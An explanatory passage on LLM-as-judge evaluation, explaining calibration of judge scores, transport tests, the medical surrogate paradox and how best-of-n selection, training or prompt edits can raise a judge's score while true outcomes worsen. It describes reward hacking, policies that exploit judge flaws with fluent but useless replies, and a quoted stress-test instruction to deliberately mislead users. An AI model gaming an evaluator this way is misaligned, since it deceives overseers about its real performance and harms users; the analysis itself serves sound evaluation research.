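# When optimising a cheap evaluation score breaks its link to the true outcome

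## The score, the outcome and the rule that links them

A surrogate score is a cheap measurement that people use in place of an outcome that is too expensive or slow to measure every time. Doctors track blood pressure, for example, because waiting to see who has a stroke would take too long. Developers of AI systems ask a language model to rate their system's answers because expert judgement is expensive and watching whether users stay can take a year. They then use a rule, sometimes explicit but often only assumed, to estimate the outcome from the score. A team learns this rule from the outputs of one system. The rule can be badly wrong for a different system, especially one tuned to raise the score, even if the scores look as good as ever.

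### The pieces

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) sets out the problem in notation that can be illustrated with an invented example. A software company runs a support assistant. A customer writes a message, the prompt X, and the assistant sends back a response A. The configuration that turns prompts into responses (the model, its standing instructions and its settings) is a policy, usually written π. Changing even one line of the instructions creates a new policy.

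A second language model, the judge, reads the message and the reply and rates the reply between 0 and 1. This rating is the surrogate score S. The company wants to know the true outcome Y, which is 1 if the reply solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. To measure Y, someone has to call the customer a week later. Each call yields one oracle label, a measurement of the true outcome or of the best available stand-in for it.

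The value of a policy is the mean of Y over the prompts it faces, V(π) = E[Y], when the responses come from π. For the support assistant, it is the share of customers whose problem gets solved. "The new assistant solves 72 per cent of problems" is a level claim, because it states the policy's value. "The new assistant is better than the old one" only ranks two policies. Ranking requires less accuracy from the score, because a rule that overrates every policy by ten points makes every level claim wrong but doesn't change the ranking.

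An oracle label can be wrong. A customer may say the problem is solved out of politeness, or because they have not yet noticed that it is back. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the oracle label agrees on average with the judgement people would reach under ideal deliberation, and they treat the choice of oracle as a question of governance that their statistics cannot settle. In their main benchmark, the oracle is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, and the judge is the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, working from identical instructions. The benchmark therefore measures how well a cheap model's ratings can stand in for an expensive model's ratings, but not whether either model's ratings match what human users would say.

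### Why teams use a surrogate at all

Teams use an LLM judge's score because it is quicker and cheaper to get than the true outcome. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a human rating takes minutes per item, while a judge call takes seconds and costs cents. One software release can trigger thousands of judge calls, and no team would contact that many customers before each release.

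In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, an oracle label from GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. They put the cost of oracle labels for 25,000 responses (5,000 prompts under each of five policies) at $55. Judge scores for the same responses cost $3.50, and the oracle labels needed to learn the rule added $0.55, enough for about 250 labels at those prices. The total was $4.05, excluding any later check on the rule. The ratio would presumably be much larger if people replaced GPT-5 as the oracle.

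Without oracle labels, the judge's score is an unreliable measure of the outcome, because judges and people use the scale differently. On a scale of 1 to 5, the gap between them is often half a point or more, as *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also notes. A team that sees a lower average after a release then cannot tell whether the model is worse or the judge is harsher.

### Learning the calibration function

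The usual remedy is to keep the judge unchanged and learn a rule that converts its scores into expected outcomes. The company samples replies from its present assistant, the base policy, has the judge score them, phones the customers who received them to learn the outcomes, and fits the rule to these pairs. This rule, the calibration function f, can take many forms. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a method that fits a straight line from 50 to 100 labelled items, and a much more flexible one that uses a neural network to map the whole distribution of judge scores onto the distribution of human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats the judge's scores as ordered ratings drawn from a distribution, and also learns the mapping from a small labelled set.

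Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing rule with the smallest sum of squared differences between its predictions and the observed outcomes. Under a non-decreasing rule, a higher score never gets a lower prediction. Nothing else constrains the shape, so the fit can climb steeply in one place and stay flat in another.

Suppose the company has rung forty customers, ten at each of four scores, and counted the share whose problem was gone.

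| Judge score S | Share solved | Fitted value f(S) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The fitting procedure moves up the scores and checks for any drop in the outcomes. The outcomes rise from 0.5 to 0.7, so it leaves them unchanged. They then fall from 0.7 to 0.6, which the rule forbids, so the procedure replaces both values with their average, 0.65, the single value with the smallest squared error for the pair. It then checks the new value against its neighbours. The sequence is now 0.5, 0.65, 0.65, 0.8, which has no drops, so the fit is finished. With ten customers at each score, the drop amounted to a single phone call, so little is lost by ignoring it. But if the judge really did overrate some glib kind of reply that clusters around a score of 0.8, the same step would hide a real pattern.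 Landesberg and Narayan defend the non-decreasing shape as a way to steady the fit, and their case for the correctness of the estimates does not depend on it.

The outcomes and the fitted values both average 0.65. These averages always match, because the fit replaces each outcome in a pool of neighbours with the pool's mean, which leaves the total unchanged. The raw scores average 0.75. If the company had read them as the share of problems solved, it would have overstated its assistant's success rate by ten percentage points. The calibration function removes that error.

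The two averages match for the base policy, but the arithmetic makes them match whatever the labelled replies are like. The match is therefore no evidence that the rule suits replies from any other policy.

### Response length as a second input

The best-known bias in model judges is a preference for long answers. It is hard to measure because longer answers are sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two comparisons to separate length from quality. The first pairs an answer with a padded version of itself, so that only a judge that favours length as such would prefer the longer one. The second pairs a complete answer with a truncated one, so the longer answer is better. On the first comparison, where zero means no preference, the judges labelled Pro, Llama and Flash favoured the padded answer by 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the unpadded one, at −0.12.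 All four recognised completeness, choosing the complete answer over the truncated one between 88 and 100 per cent of the time.

Suppose that, among the assistant's replies that score 0.8, short ones solve the problem 75 per cent of the time and long ones 55 per cent, because part of a long reply's score is credit for its length. If the base policy produces the two in equal numbers, a rule based only on the score predicts a success rate of 65 per cent for all of them, which is right on average. If the company then instructs the assistant to be thorough and every reply comes out long, the rule still predicts 65 per cent at that score, but the true rate is 55 per cent.

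Landesberg and Narayan therefore offer a two-stage version of the fit. The first stage fits a smooth curve to the score and the response length together to produce a single index. The second stage ranks the responses by that index and runs isotonic regression on the ranks, so the averages still match. They write the result f(S, X) and count length among the covariates X, although strictly it belongs to the response. Averaged over all their settings, adding length raised the share of policy pairs that the method ordered correctly from 91.8 to 94.4 per cent, but the typical error in the estimated values rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

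Length preferences differ between judges, so a correction learned for one can't be assumed to work for another. People also have this preference. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, found a length bias of 17.3 per cent for model judges and 12.9 per cent for human evaluators. When the oracle label is a human rating, some of the credit for length is therefore part of the outcome, and a calibration function that takes length as an input should remove only the excess. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) generalises the idea by treating each bias as a miscalibration within a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer than the other. The team specifies some of these groups, and the method must find the others in the data. Adding an input such as length corrects only the distortion it measures, and a policy can still gain undeserved score through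 confidence, flattery or formatting.

### Scores beyond the labelled range

The forty phone calls covered scores from 0.6 to 0.9. A score of 0.75 poses no problem, because the rule's value there must lie between its values at 0.7 and 0.8, which are both 0.65. A score of 0.97 is outside the range of the data, where isotonic regression repeats the value at the nearest end of the range. It predicts 0.8 for every score above 0.9 and 0.5 for every score below 0.6. A straight-line rule would keep rising above 0.9, with no more evidence to support it.

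Flatness is the more cautious of these behaviours, but it's still a guess. Replies scoring 0.97 may solve nearly every problem, or they may get that score by exploiting flaws in the judge. Landesberg and Narayan measure the share of a new policy's scores that fall outside the labelled range. By default, they withhold level claims when that share exceeds 5 per cent and the rule is flat at the edge. At the 5 per cent threshold, out-of-range responses can shift the estimated value by at most 0.05, because outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and each prediction can therefore be wrong by at most 1.

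Having few labels in part of the range causes a milder form of the same problem. In a second experiment, on short programming problems with unit tests as the oracle, Landesberg and Narayan included a policy that wrote deliberately buggy code. The judge scored 31 per cent of that policy's answers below the 10th percentile of the base policy's scores, where there were few labels for fitting the calibration function.

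### Residuals, and how the link itself can change

For any one response the residual is the true outcome minus the prediction, ε = Y − f(S, X). A customer whose problem is solved after a reply with a prediction of 0.8 contributes +0.2, and one whose problem persists contributes −0.8. Single residuals are large and uninformative. Their mean is what counts, because for any new policy π′

V(π′) − E[f(S, X)] = E[Y − f(S, X)] = E[ε],

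where all the averages run over the new policy's responses. The left-hand side is the error the company makes if it reports the average prediction as the policy's value. It equals the mean residual exactly, with no assumption about the judge or the shape of f. When the mean residual under π′ is zero, the calibration function transports to π′: the company learned it on one policy and it stays correct on average for another. Labelling a small sample of the new policy's responses lets the company check this, and the check is the transport test.

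A calibration function can meet new conditions in two quite different ways. The prompts may change. Perhaps a price rise brings in a wave of billing complaints, which are harder to resolve than forgotten passwords, and the judge's scores fall. If replies with a score of 0.6 still solve half of the problems they address, and likewise at the other scores, then the rule remains sound and the average prediction falls along with the true value. (It need not go so well. Billing replies might look better to the judge than they are.)

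The other change is in the link between score and outcome. Very different replies can get the same score, and a new policy can change the mix of replies at that score. This can happen even when the customers' prompts and the judge stay the same, and a given reply would help a given customer just as much whichever policy wrote it. Suppose two kinds of reply score 0.9: correct fixes, and warm, fluent replies that fix nothing. Under the base policy, eight in ten replies at that score are correct fixes, so f(0.9) = 0.8. The company then rewrites the assistant's instructions to make it more reassuring, and under the new policy only four in ten are correct fixes. The rule still predicts 0.8, but the true value is 0.4, so the mean residual at that score is −0.4.

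Landesberg and Narayan stress this distinction because the usual precaution against changing data, comparing new inputs with old ones, cannot detect a change in the rule that links the score to the outcome. A company that tests both assistants on the same thousand messages has ruled out any difference in the prompts, but this may give it false confidence.

### Two senses of "adversarial policy"

A policy is adversarial when, on average, the calibration function predicts higher outcomes for its responses than they achieve, so that its mean residual (true outcome minus predicted outcome) is negative. An assistant that gives useless replies is not adversarial if the calibration function predicts that they are useless.

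Such a policy can be built deliberately as a stress test. One of the five policies in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark runs on the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant that deliberately confuses and misleads the user." They included it to test whether an evaluation detects a system known to be bad, and did not search for replies that the judge would overrate.

It can also arise through optimisation against the score. A developer generates many replies to each message and keeps the one the judge scores highest, or trains the assistant with the judge's score as its reward. Even if no one intends harm, this favours whatever raises the score, including replies that score higher than they deserve. The resulting policy's replies would probably cluster near the top of the score range, where the saboteur's replies seldom land, so catching the written saboteur is only weak evidence that the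 same evaluation would catch the optimised policy.

In research on game-playing, an adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat a particular opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such agents against the Go program KataGo. The agents won more than 97 per cent of their games by luring KataGo into blunders, though amateurs could beat these agents.

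## How a higher score can go with a worse outcome

A change to a system can raise the judge's scores and still make the outcome worse, even when the team's labelled data show that higher scores go with better outcomes. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined it as a case where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the true outcome. A doctor therefore can't infer the direction of the third effect from the directions of the first two.

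Landesberg and Narayan describe the same problem in evaluations that rely on model judges. In their example, a team ships configuration A because a judge that rewards length and style rated it above B, and then finds that users hate it.

### The heart-drug trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, so drugs that suppress them looked like a way to save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that one such drug was approved on this reasoning. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the reasoning in patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with encainide, flecainide or moricizine, randomly assigning them to a drug or a placebo. The drugs were therefore known to improve the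 surrogate, the extra beats, before the comparison began. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many of the patients on them were dying.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

After an average of ten months, 8.3 per cent of the patients on the drugs had died, against 3.5 per cent of those on placebo, a difference that the medical digest Journal Watch (1991) called highly significant. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the doctors had hoped to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so doctors could not have detected the danger from these milder harms. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused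 the deaths.

Fleming and DeMets (1996) concluded in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate can replace a clinical outcome only if a treatment's effects on the surrogate reliably predict its effects on the outcome. A comparison between patients can't establish this. It had shown that people with more irregular heartbeats died more often, but doctors needed to know how suppressing those beats with a drug would affect deaths. Lecture slides from the University of Washington reproduce Fleming and DeMets's list of reasons why surrogates fail. The surrogate may lie off the causal path of the disease, so that changing it doesn't change the outcome. Or the disease may have several causal paths, and the treatment may act only on the one that runs through the surrogate. Either would explain why a drug helps less than expected, but a drug that raises mortality must also be doing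 some harm of its own.

### Prentice's criterion

Before this trial's results, Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He deliberately required only this yes-or-no link, because a criterion that also demanded the size of the effect would be much harder to apply.

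To make the definition usable, he turned it into a condition on the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. For a single score and a single outcome, with Z standing for the treatment (or the policy), the condition becomes

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

For a score to serve as a surrogate for the outcome, knowing which treatment produced the score must not help predict the outcome once the score is known. The score must also carry some information about the outcome, since otherwise pure noise would qualify. The support assistant's score fails the first condition, because replies written under the reassuring new instructions solved fewer problems than the old version's replies with the same score.

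Prentice used breast cancer screening trials to show how hard the criterion is to meet. These trials take many years to show an effect on deaths, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. For the criterion to hold, women without such a diagnosis must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. But women with the diagnosis must also share the same risk, screened or not, so the definition must be narrow enough to exclude tumours that screening makes easier to cure.

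Whether a measure is a surrogate in this sense depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but was unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a judge that is adequate for comparing two sizes of the same model may be useless for comparing two sets of instructions about tone. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept, because a surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment. He pointed to a large heart-disease trial in which the treated group's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved, without the expected difference in deaths from coronary disease.

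AI products face a more basic obstacle. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that an ordinary offline evaluation scores a model's outputs, while the business measures users' behaviour, so no one observes both on the same unit. The support company avoids this problem only because it phones the customer who received the scored reply.

Transport is a weaker property than Prentice's criterion. If the link between score and outcome is the same under two policies, and the calibration function captures that link at every score either policy produces, then the mean residual is zero under both. But the mean residual can also be zero when these conditions don't hold, because overestimates at some scores can cancel underestimates at others.

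### The criterion does not fix the direction

The paradox can occur even when Prentice's condition holds. Chen and colleagues showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet the criteria statisticians had proposed up to then. In one invented example of how this can happen, a judge scores each reply 1, 2 or 3. The share of problems solved at each score is the same whichever policy wrote the reply, so the condition holds exactly.

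| Score | Share solved | Old policy's replies | New policy's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 60% |

Replies that score 3 solve the problem slightly less often than replies that score 2, perhaps because they are too elaborate to follow. Among the old policy's replies, the score correlates positively with the outcome, at about 0.37, because the poor replies with low scores outweigh the few replies that score 3. The new policy raises the mean score from 1.9 to 2.4, but the share of problems solved falls from 76 to 66 per cent.

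A calibration function that can decrease as well as increase would correctly predict 66 per cent for the new policy. Isotonic regression fits only non-decreasing functions, so it pools scores 2 and 3 at their joint average under the old policy, 87.5 per cent. It therefore predicts 76 per cent for both policies, and the new policy's mean residual is −0.10. The non-decreasing constraint makes the fit more stable on small samples, but here it removes the only sign of trouble in the data, which is that the average outcome is lower at score 3 than at score 2.

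*Criteria for surrogate end points* therefore introduced the stronger notions of a consistent and a strictly consistent surrogate, which are meant to rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues, that together do so:

1. Under each treatment, a higher surrogate goes with a higher chance that the outcome exceeds any given level.
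2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that the chance of exceeding any given value is at least as high as without it.
3. At any given value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The judge with three scores breaks the first condition, because outcomes drop between 2 and 3. The reassuring support assistant breaks the third. A team can check the second condition from scores alone, and the first, for the base policy, from labels it already has. The third condition compares outcomes under both policies at the same score, so checking it requires outcomes from the new policy, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) criticises earlier conditions on similar grounds and offers alternatives that involve only observed data.

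### Three ways the paradox arises

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, found that if the paradox occurs, at least one of three causes must be present.

The treatment may improve the surrogate but harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice had already described how a cancer drug can shrink the tumour and also be toxic enough to kill the patient. Hormone replacement therapy may be another example. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but in a placebo-controlled trial it increased cardiac events.

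The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. If damage to the heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, the two would be correlated, but a drug that suppressed the beats would not repair the damage. The drug would then have no benefit to offset any harm it did. This confounding makes the correlation a poor guide to the effect of changing the surrogate.

The third cause is that the score can rise for people whose outcomes don't depend on it and fall for people whose outcomes do. Suppose 60 per cent of the support company's customers have forgotten a password and will get back into their accounts whatever the reply looks like. The other 40 per cent have billing problems, and each extra 0.1 of judge score raises their chance of a solution by ten percentage points. A new policy writes more polished password replies, which score 0.1 higher, and worse billing replies, which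 score 0.1 lower. The average score rises by 0.02, but the share of problems solved falls by four percentage points. A calibration function that took the type of message as an input would predict the fall, provided the link between score and outcome within each type stayed the same.

The first two causes are ordinary with a model judge. The judge's score has no effect on the customer, who never sees it, whereas blood pressure can damage an artery. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the score as a measurement of the response, not as a step in a causal chain towards the outcome. Any effect a new policy has on the customer bypasses the score, and the score and the outcome correlate only because some of the same features of the reply influence both. Whether the paradox occurs depends on which of those features the new policy changes.

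### A model with quality and style

The simplest way to see this is a model with two features. Each reply has a quality q and a style g, where g is the degree to which the style pleases the judge. Across the base policy's replies, q and g are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge rewards both. The customer benefits from quality and loses a little from style, perhaps because a soothing reply delays a call to someone who could help:

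S = q + g

Y = q − 0.5g

The outcome here runs on a continuous scale, with the base policy's average at zero. Because q and g are independent, their contributions to the variances simply add up:

Var(S) = 1 + 1 = 2

Var(Y) = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

Cov(S, Y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The correlation is 0.5/√(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32. The slope of the calibration function is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so f(S) = 0.25S. When one of the base policy's replies scores a point above average, half a point of that comes from quality and half from style, on average. The quality adds 0.5 to the outcome and the style subtracts 0.25, so the expected outcome is 0.25 above average.

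Now suppose a new policy adds 2 to the style of every reply and leaves quality unchanged. The score rises by 2 and the calibration function predicts a gain of 0.5, but the true outcome falls by 1. The mean residual is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The company would rank the new policy above the old one and get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

A policy that adds *a* to quality and *b* to style has a predicted gain of 0.25(*a* + *b*) and a true gain of *a* − 0.5*b*. Its mean residual is the true gain minus the predicted gain, or 0.75(*a* − *b*). All four policies in this table raise the mean score by 2.

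| Added to quality (a) | Added to style (b) | Predicted gain | True gain | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The calibration function holds for the new policy only when a equals b, meaning that the policy raises quality and style in the same proportion in which they contribute to high scores under the base policy. A policy that leans somewhat towards style still helps the customer, but less than predicted. Once b is more than twice a, the score rises while the outcome gets worse. A developer can cause this by writing instructions about warmth, and selecting or training on the score can cause it without anyone asking for it.

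The style-only policy meets the first two conditions that Parast and colleagues proposed. Its scores are higher across the whole distribution, and among its own replies a higher score still goes with a better outcome. It fails the third condition at every score. Without the extra style, a reply that scores s would have scored s − 2 and had an average outcome of 0.25(s − 2). The extra style lowers the average outcome by 1, to 0.25s − 1.5, which is 1.5 below what the calibration function predicts.

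### Why more labels from the base policy don't help

A careful team might respond by labelling more of the base policy's replies. In this model, 100 labels give a predicted gain for the style-only policy of about 0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly ±0.29. With 10,000 labels, the interval shrinks to about ±0.03 but is still centred on 0.5. The true gain is −1, so the extra labels only make the team more certain of a wrong estimate.

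Collecting more labels from the base policy would not solve this problem. Suppose there is a second world in which the outcome is 0.25S plus independent noise with variance 1.125, and anything that raises the score by a point raises the outcome by 0.25. The base policy's scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution there as in the first world, the one with quality and style. But the new policy raises the outcome by 0.5 in the second world and lowers it by 1 in the first. A company that sees only the base policy's scores and outcomes can't tell which world it is in.

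Ten labels from the new policy are enough to distinguish the two. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 1.06, so the mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.34, and a true mean of −1.5 would be easy to detect.

Measuring style directly would also work, for the same reason that response length can be a useful second input. Since q = S − g, the outcome equals S − 1.5g, and a calibration function given both S and g would correctly predict the loss of 1. It could learn the effect of style from the base policy's replies because their style varies. If every reply of the base policy had the same style, the score and the outcome would both equal q and would correlate perfectly, but the company would have no data on how a change in style affects the outcome. The slope would then be 1, the predicted gain for the style-only policy would be 2, and the mean residual would be −3, twice as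 bad as before.

### What a judge–human correlation establishes

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how well its scores correlate with human ratings. A positive correlation means that higher scores tended to go with higher ratings in the sample, so the score holds information that a calibration function can use. A correlation of 0.32, for example, means that a straight-line rule accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the ratings.

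A correlation doesn't establish that the scores are at the right level, because adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. It also depends heavily on which replies are in the sample. Suppose the company tests its judge on a mixture of very good and very bad replies, so that quality has a variance of 4 and style keeps its variance of 1. The correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.76 and the slope rises to 0.7, even though the judge makes the same mistakes. A rule with that slope predicts a gain of 1.4 from the style-only policy, which still loses 1, so the prediction error is larger than before despite the higher correlation.

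Rechecking the correlation on the new policy's replies would not reveal the problem either. Adding a constant to style changes no variance or covariance, so the correlation is still 0.32. The problem shows only when the two policies are compared. If the company pools equal numbers of replies from both, the correlation falls to exactly zero, because the negative association between the policies cancels the positive association within each.

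Schultzberg separates claims that people tend to conflate when they call an evaluation validated. One is that a judge agrees with humans on single outputs, and another is that a benchmark ranks whole models as people do. Neither establishes that when a team alters its system, a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome. That requires evidence of surrogacy across many interventions. He also shows that a judge can reverse the sign of the measured effect if its accuracy differs between the two versions of the system being compared.

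Suppose 70 per cent of the old assistant's replies are good, and the judge passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad. The pass rate is 69 per cent, and the judge agrees with the true label on 87 per cent of replies. The new assistant writes only 60 per cent good replies. If the judge were equally accurate on them, the pass rate would drop to 62 per cent, which understates the true fall of ten points but is in the right direction. But the new assistant's bad replies are more fluent, and the judge passes half of them, along with 95 per cent of the good ones, so the pass rate rises to 77 per cent. The 87 per cent agreement was correct for the old assistant, and scoring more of the new assistant's replies would only measure the misleading rise more precisely.

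## What optimisation does to the link

Optimising a score can break a calibration function in two ways. A developer may select high-scoring replies from those the base policy already writes. The relation between score and outcome then stays the same, but the selected replies come from the top of the score range, where the developer has few labels. Or the developer may change the assistant, by rewriting its instructions or training it on the score, until it writes replies that the base policy almost never wrote. The developer then has no labels for replies like these, even if their scores are in the usual range.

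### Selection keeps the link intact

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n selection. The assistant drafts n replies to a message, the judge scores them, and the customer gets the one with the highest score. Nobody changes the model. For a message x, let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the base policy writes reply a, let s(x, a) be that reply's score, and treat scores as continuous, so that no two drafts tie. A draft wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so the customer receives reply a with probability

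πₙ(a | x) = n · F(s(x, a))ⁿ⁻¹ · π₀(a | x),

where F(s) is the share of the base policy's replies to that message that score below s.

The multiplier n · Fⁿ⁻¹ depends on the reply only through its score. If correct fixes outnumber empty reassurances by four to one among the base policy's replies to a message at a score of 0.9, they also do so among the winners at that score. The multiplier cancels once the prompt and the score are fixed:

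πₙ(a | x, s) = π₀(a | x, s), and so Eₙ[Y | X, S] = E₀[Y | X, S].

Inferring outcomes from replies requires assuming that a given reply helps a given customer equally, whichever policy produced it. Breaking ties at random does not change this.

The same cancellation occurs when a policy multiplies the probability of each base reply by exp(S/b) and rescales, with a smaller b meaning stronger optimisation. This reweighted policy maximises the mean score minus b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its base probability, averaged over replies from the new policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a learned model of people's preferences, commonly uses this objective. Real training only approximates the ideal solution and can change the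 probabilities of two replies with the same score by different factors.

In the quality-and-style model, selecting on the score raises quality and style equally, which is the only case where the calibration function held. The guarantee applies only to the score used for selection, so if the company picks replies with one judge and calibrates another, the multiplier no longer cancels.

### A rule that ignores the prompt

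The equality holds for each prompt separately. A calibration function that takes only the score as input averages over prompts, and selection changes which prompts the replies at each score come from.

Suppose half the support company's messages are about forgotten passwords and half are about billing. The assistant solves 90 per cent of password problems and 40 per cent of billing problems, regardless of the reply's score. The judge gives only two scores, 0.5 and 0.9. Half of the password replies get 0.9, but only a tenth of the billing replies do. Five in six of the base policy's replies at 0.9 are therefore about passwords, and the calibration function maps 0.9 to a success rate of 82 per cent and 0.5 to 58 per cent.

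Now the company picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts. Nearly every password message gets a reply that scores 0.9, as do 81 per cent of billing messages. The average prediction rises from 65 to 79 per cent, but the true rate stays at 65. Within each type of message, the link between score and outcome is unchanged, so a rule that used the type as an input would have predicted no gain.

Real LLM judges show a milder version of this. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined 5,000 prompts with four candidate replies each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt. Picking the reply the judge scored highest achieved 21 per cent of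 the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. Coarse scoring also contributed to this shortfall, since the judge gave two replies the same score in 67 per cent of comparisons.

### One bad reply in a thousand

Even a rule that conditions on the prompt can fail at the highest scores. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the base policy's replies scores 1.0 but is worth only 0.1, perhaps because it assures the customer that a technician has already fixed everything. Every other reply scores at most 0.9 and is worth exactly its score. A flawed reply is selected whenever one appears among the n drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last two columns of the table also assume that the other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

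| Drafts per message (n) | Chance that the flawed reply wins | Mean score | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 33 | 3.2% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Across the base policy's replies, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.994. The score rises throughout as the number of drafts increases, but the mean outcome peaks at about 33 drafts. At 1,000 drafts, the mean outcome is lower than with no selection.

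A calibration sample of 250 labelled replies contains no flawed reply 78 per cent of the time (0.999²⁵⁰). The fitted rule is then flat above about 0.9 and predicts an outcome of roughly 0.9 for a reply whose true outcome is 0.1. The company would need about 3,000 labels for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one flawed reply. One may not be enough for isotonic regression, which with 250 labels would pool the bad outcome with about 20 good neighbours and still predict 0.83 at the top. A check for scores outside the labelled range would at least flag a problem at n = 1,000, where most winners score higher than any good reply can.

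Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this case in general terms. Let Q(u) be the mean outcome of replies at quantile u of the scores for their prompt, so that Q(0.99) describes replies that outscore 99 per cent of the others. The best of n drafts falls below quantile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its quantile therefore has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the value of best-of-n selection is

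V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Only the ranks of the scores matter, so recalibrating the judge with any strictly increasing function has no effect. V can't have more turning points than Q, and if Q never falls, neither does V. As n grows, the integral depends mostly on a smaller and smaller share of the highest scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores.

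If two judges have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most the range of outcomes times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is roughly nδ when nδ is small. A defect in the top thousandth therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000. For the same reason, testing on a pool of 100 replies per prompt cannot show that selecting from 1,000 is safe.

### Replies that the base policy almost never writes

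The base policy writes every best-of-n winner, so enough labels on base replies would eventually show how good such winners are. If the assistant itself is changed, those labels may not show how good its new replies are, however many are collected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection with training and with edits to a system's standing instructions. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular reply. Selecting from 1,000 drafts per message would find that reply about once in a million messages, but training or one new line of instructions could make it routine.

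Wahi argues that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so the base policy can usually write such a reply, and the old link is usually formally defined for it. But nobody could draw enough base replies to learn the link there. The two mechanisms therefore differ in degree, and the boundary between them depends on how many labels the company can afford.

Wahi also warns against gauging the danger by the size of a change. A large change may lead to replies that the judge scores accurately, while a small one may concentrate the policy on a flaw close to its usual behaviour. In a production example Wahi cites, a revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

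Even ordinary policies can produce very different replies. For each policy in their benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan defined a region of typical replies that contains 90 per cent of what the policy writes, and estimated its coverage, the share of the base policy's replies that fall inside it. Coverage was between 19 and 49 per cent for policies that differed meaningfully from the base. They recommend at least 70 per cent for estimating a new policy's value by reweighting old replies, and they show that coverage shrinks exponentially as replies get longer. A calibration function applied to fresh replies doesn't need this coverage, because the relation between score and outcome can stay the same even when the replies are unfamiliar. But the old labels give little evidence about whether it does.

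### Measured curves

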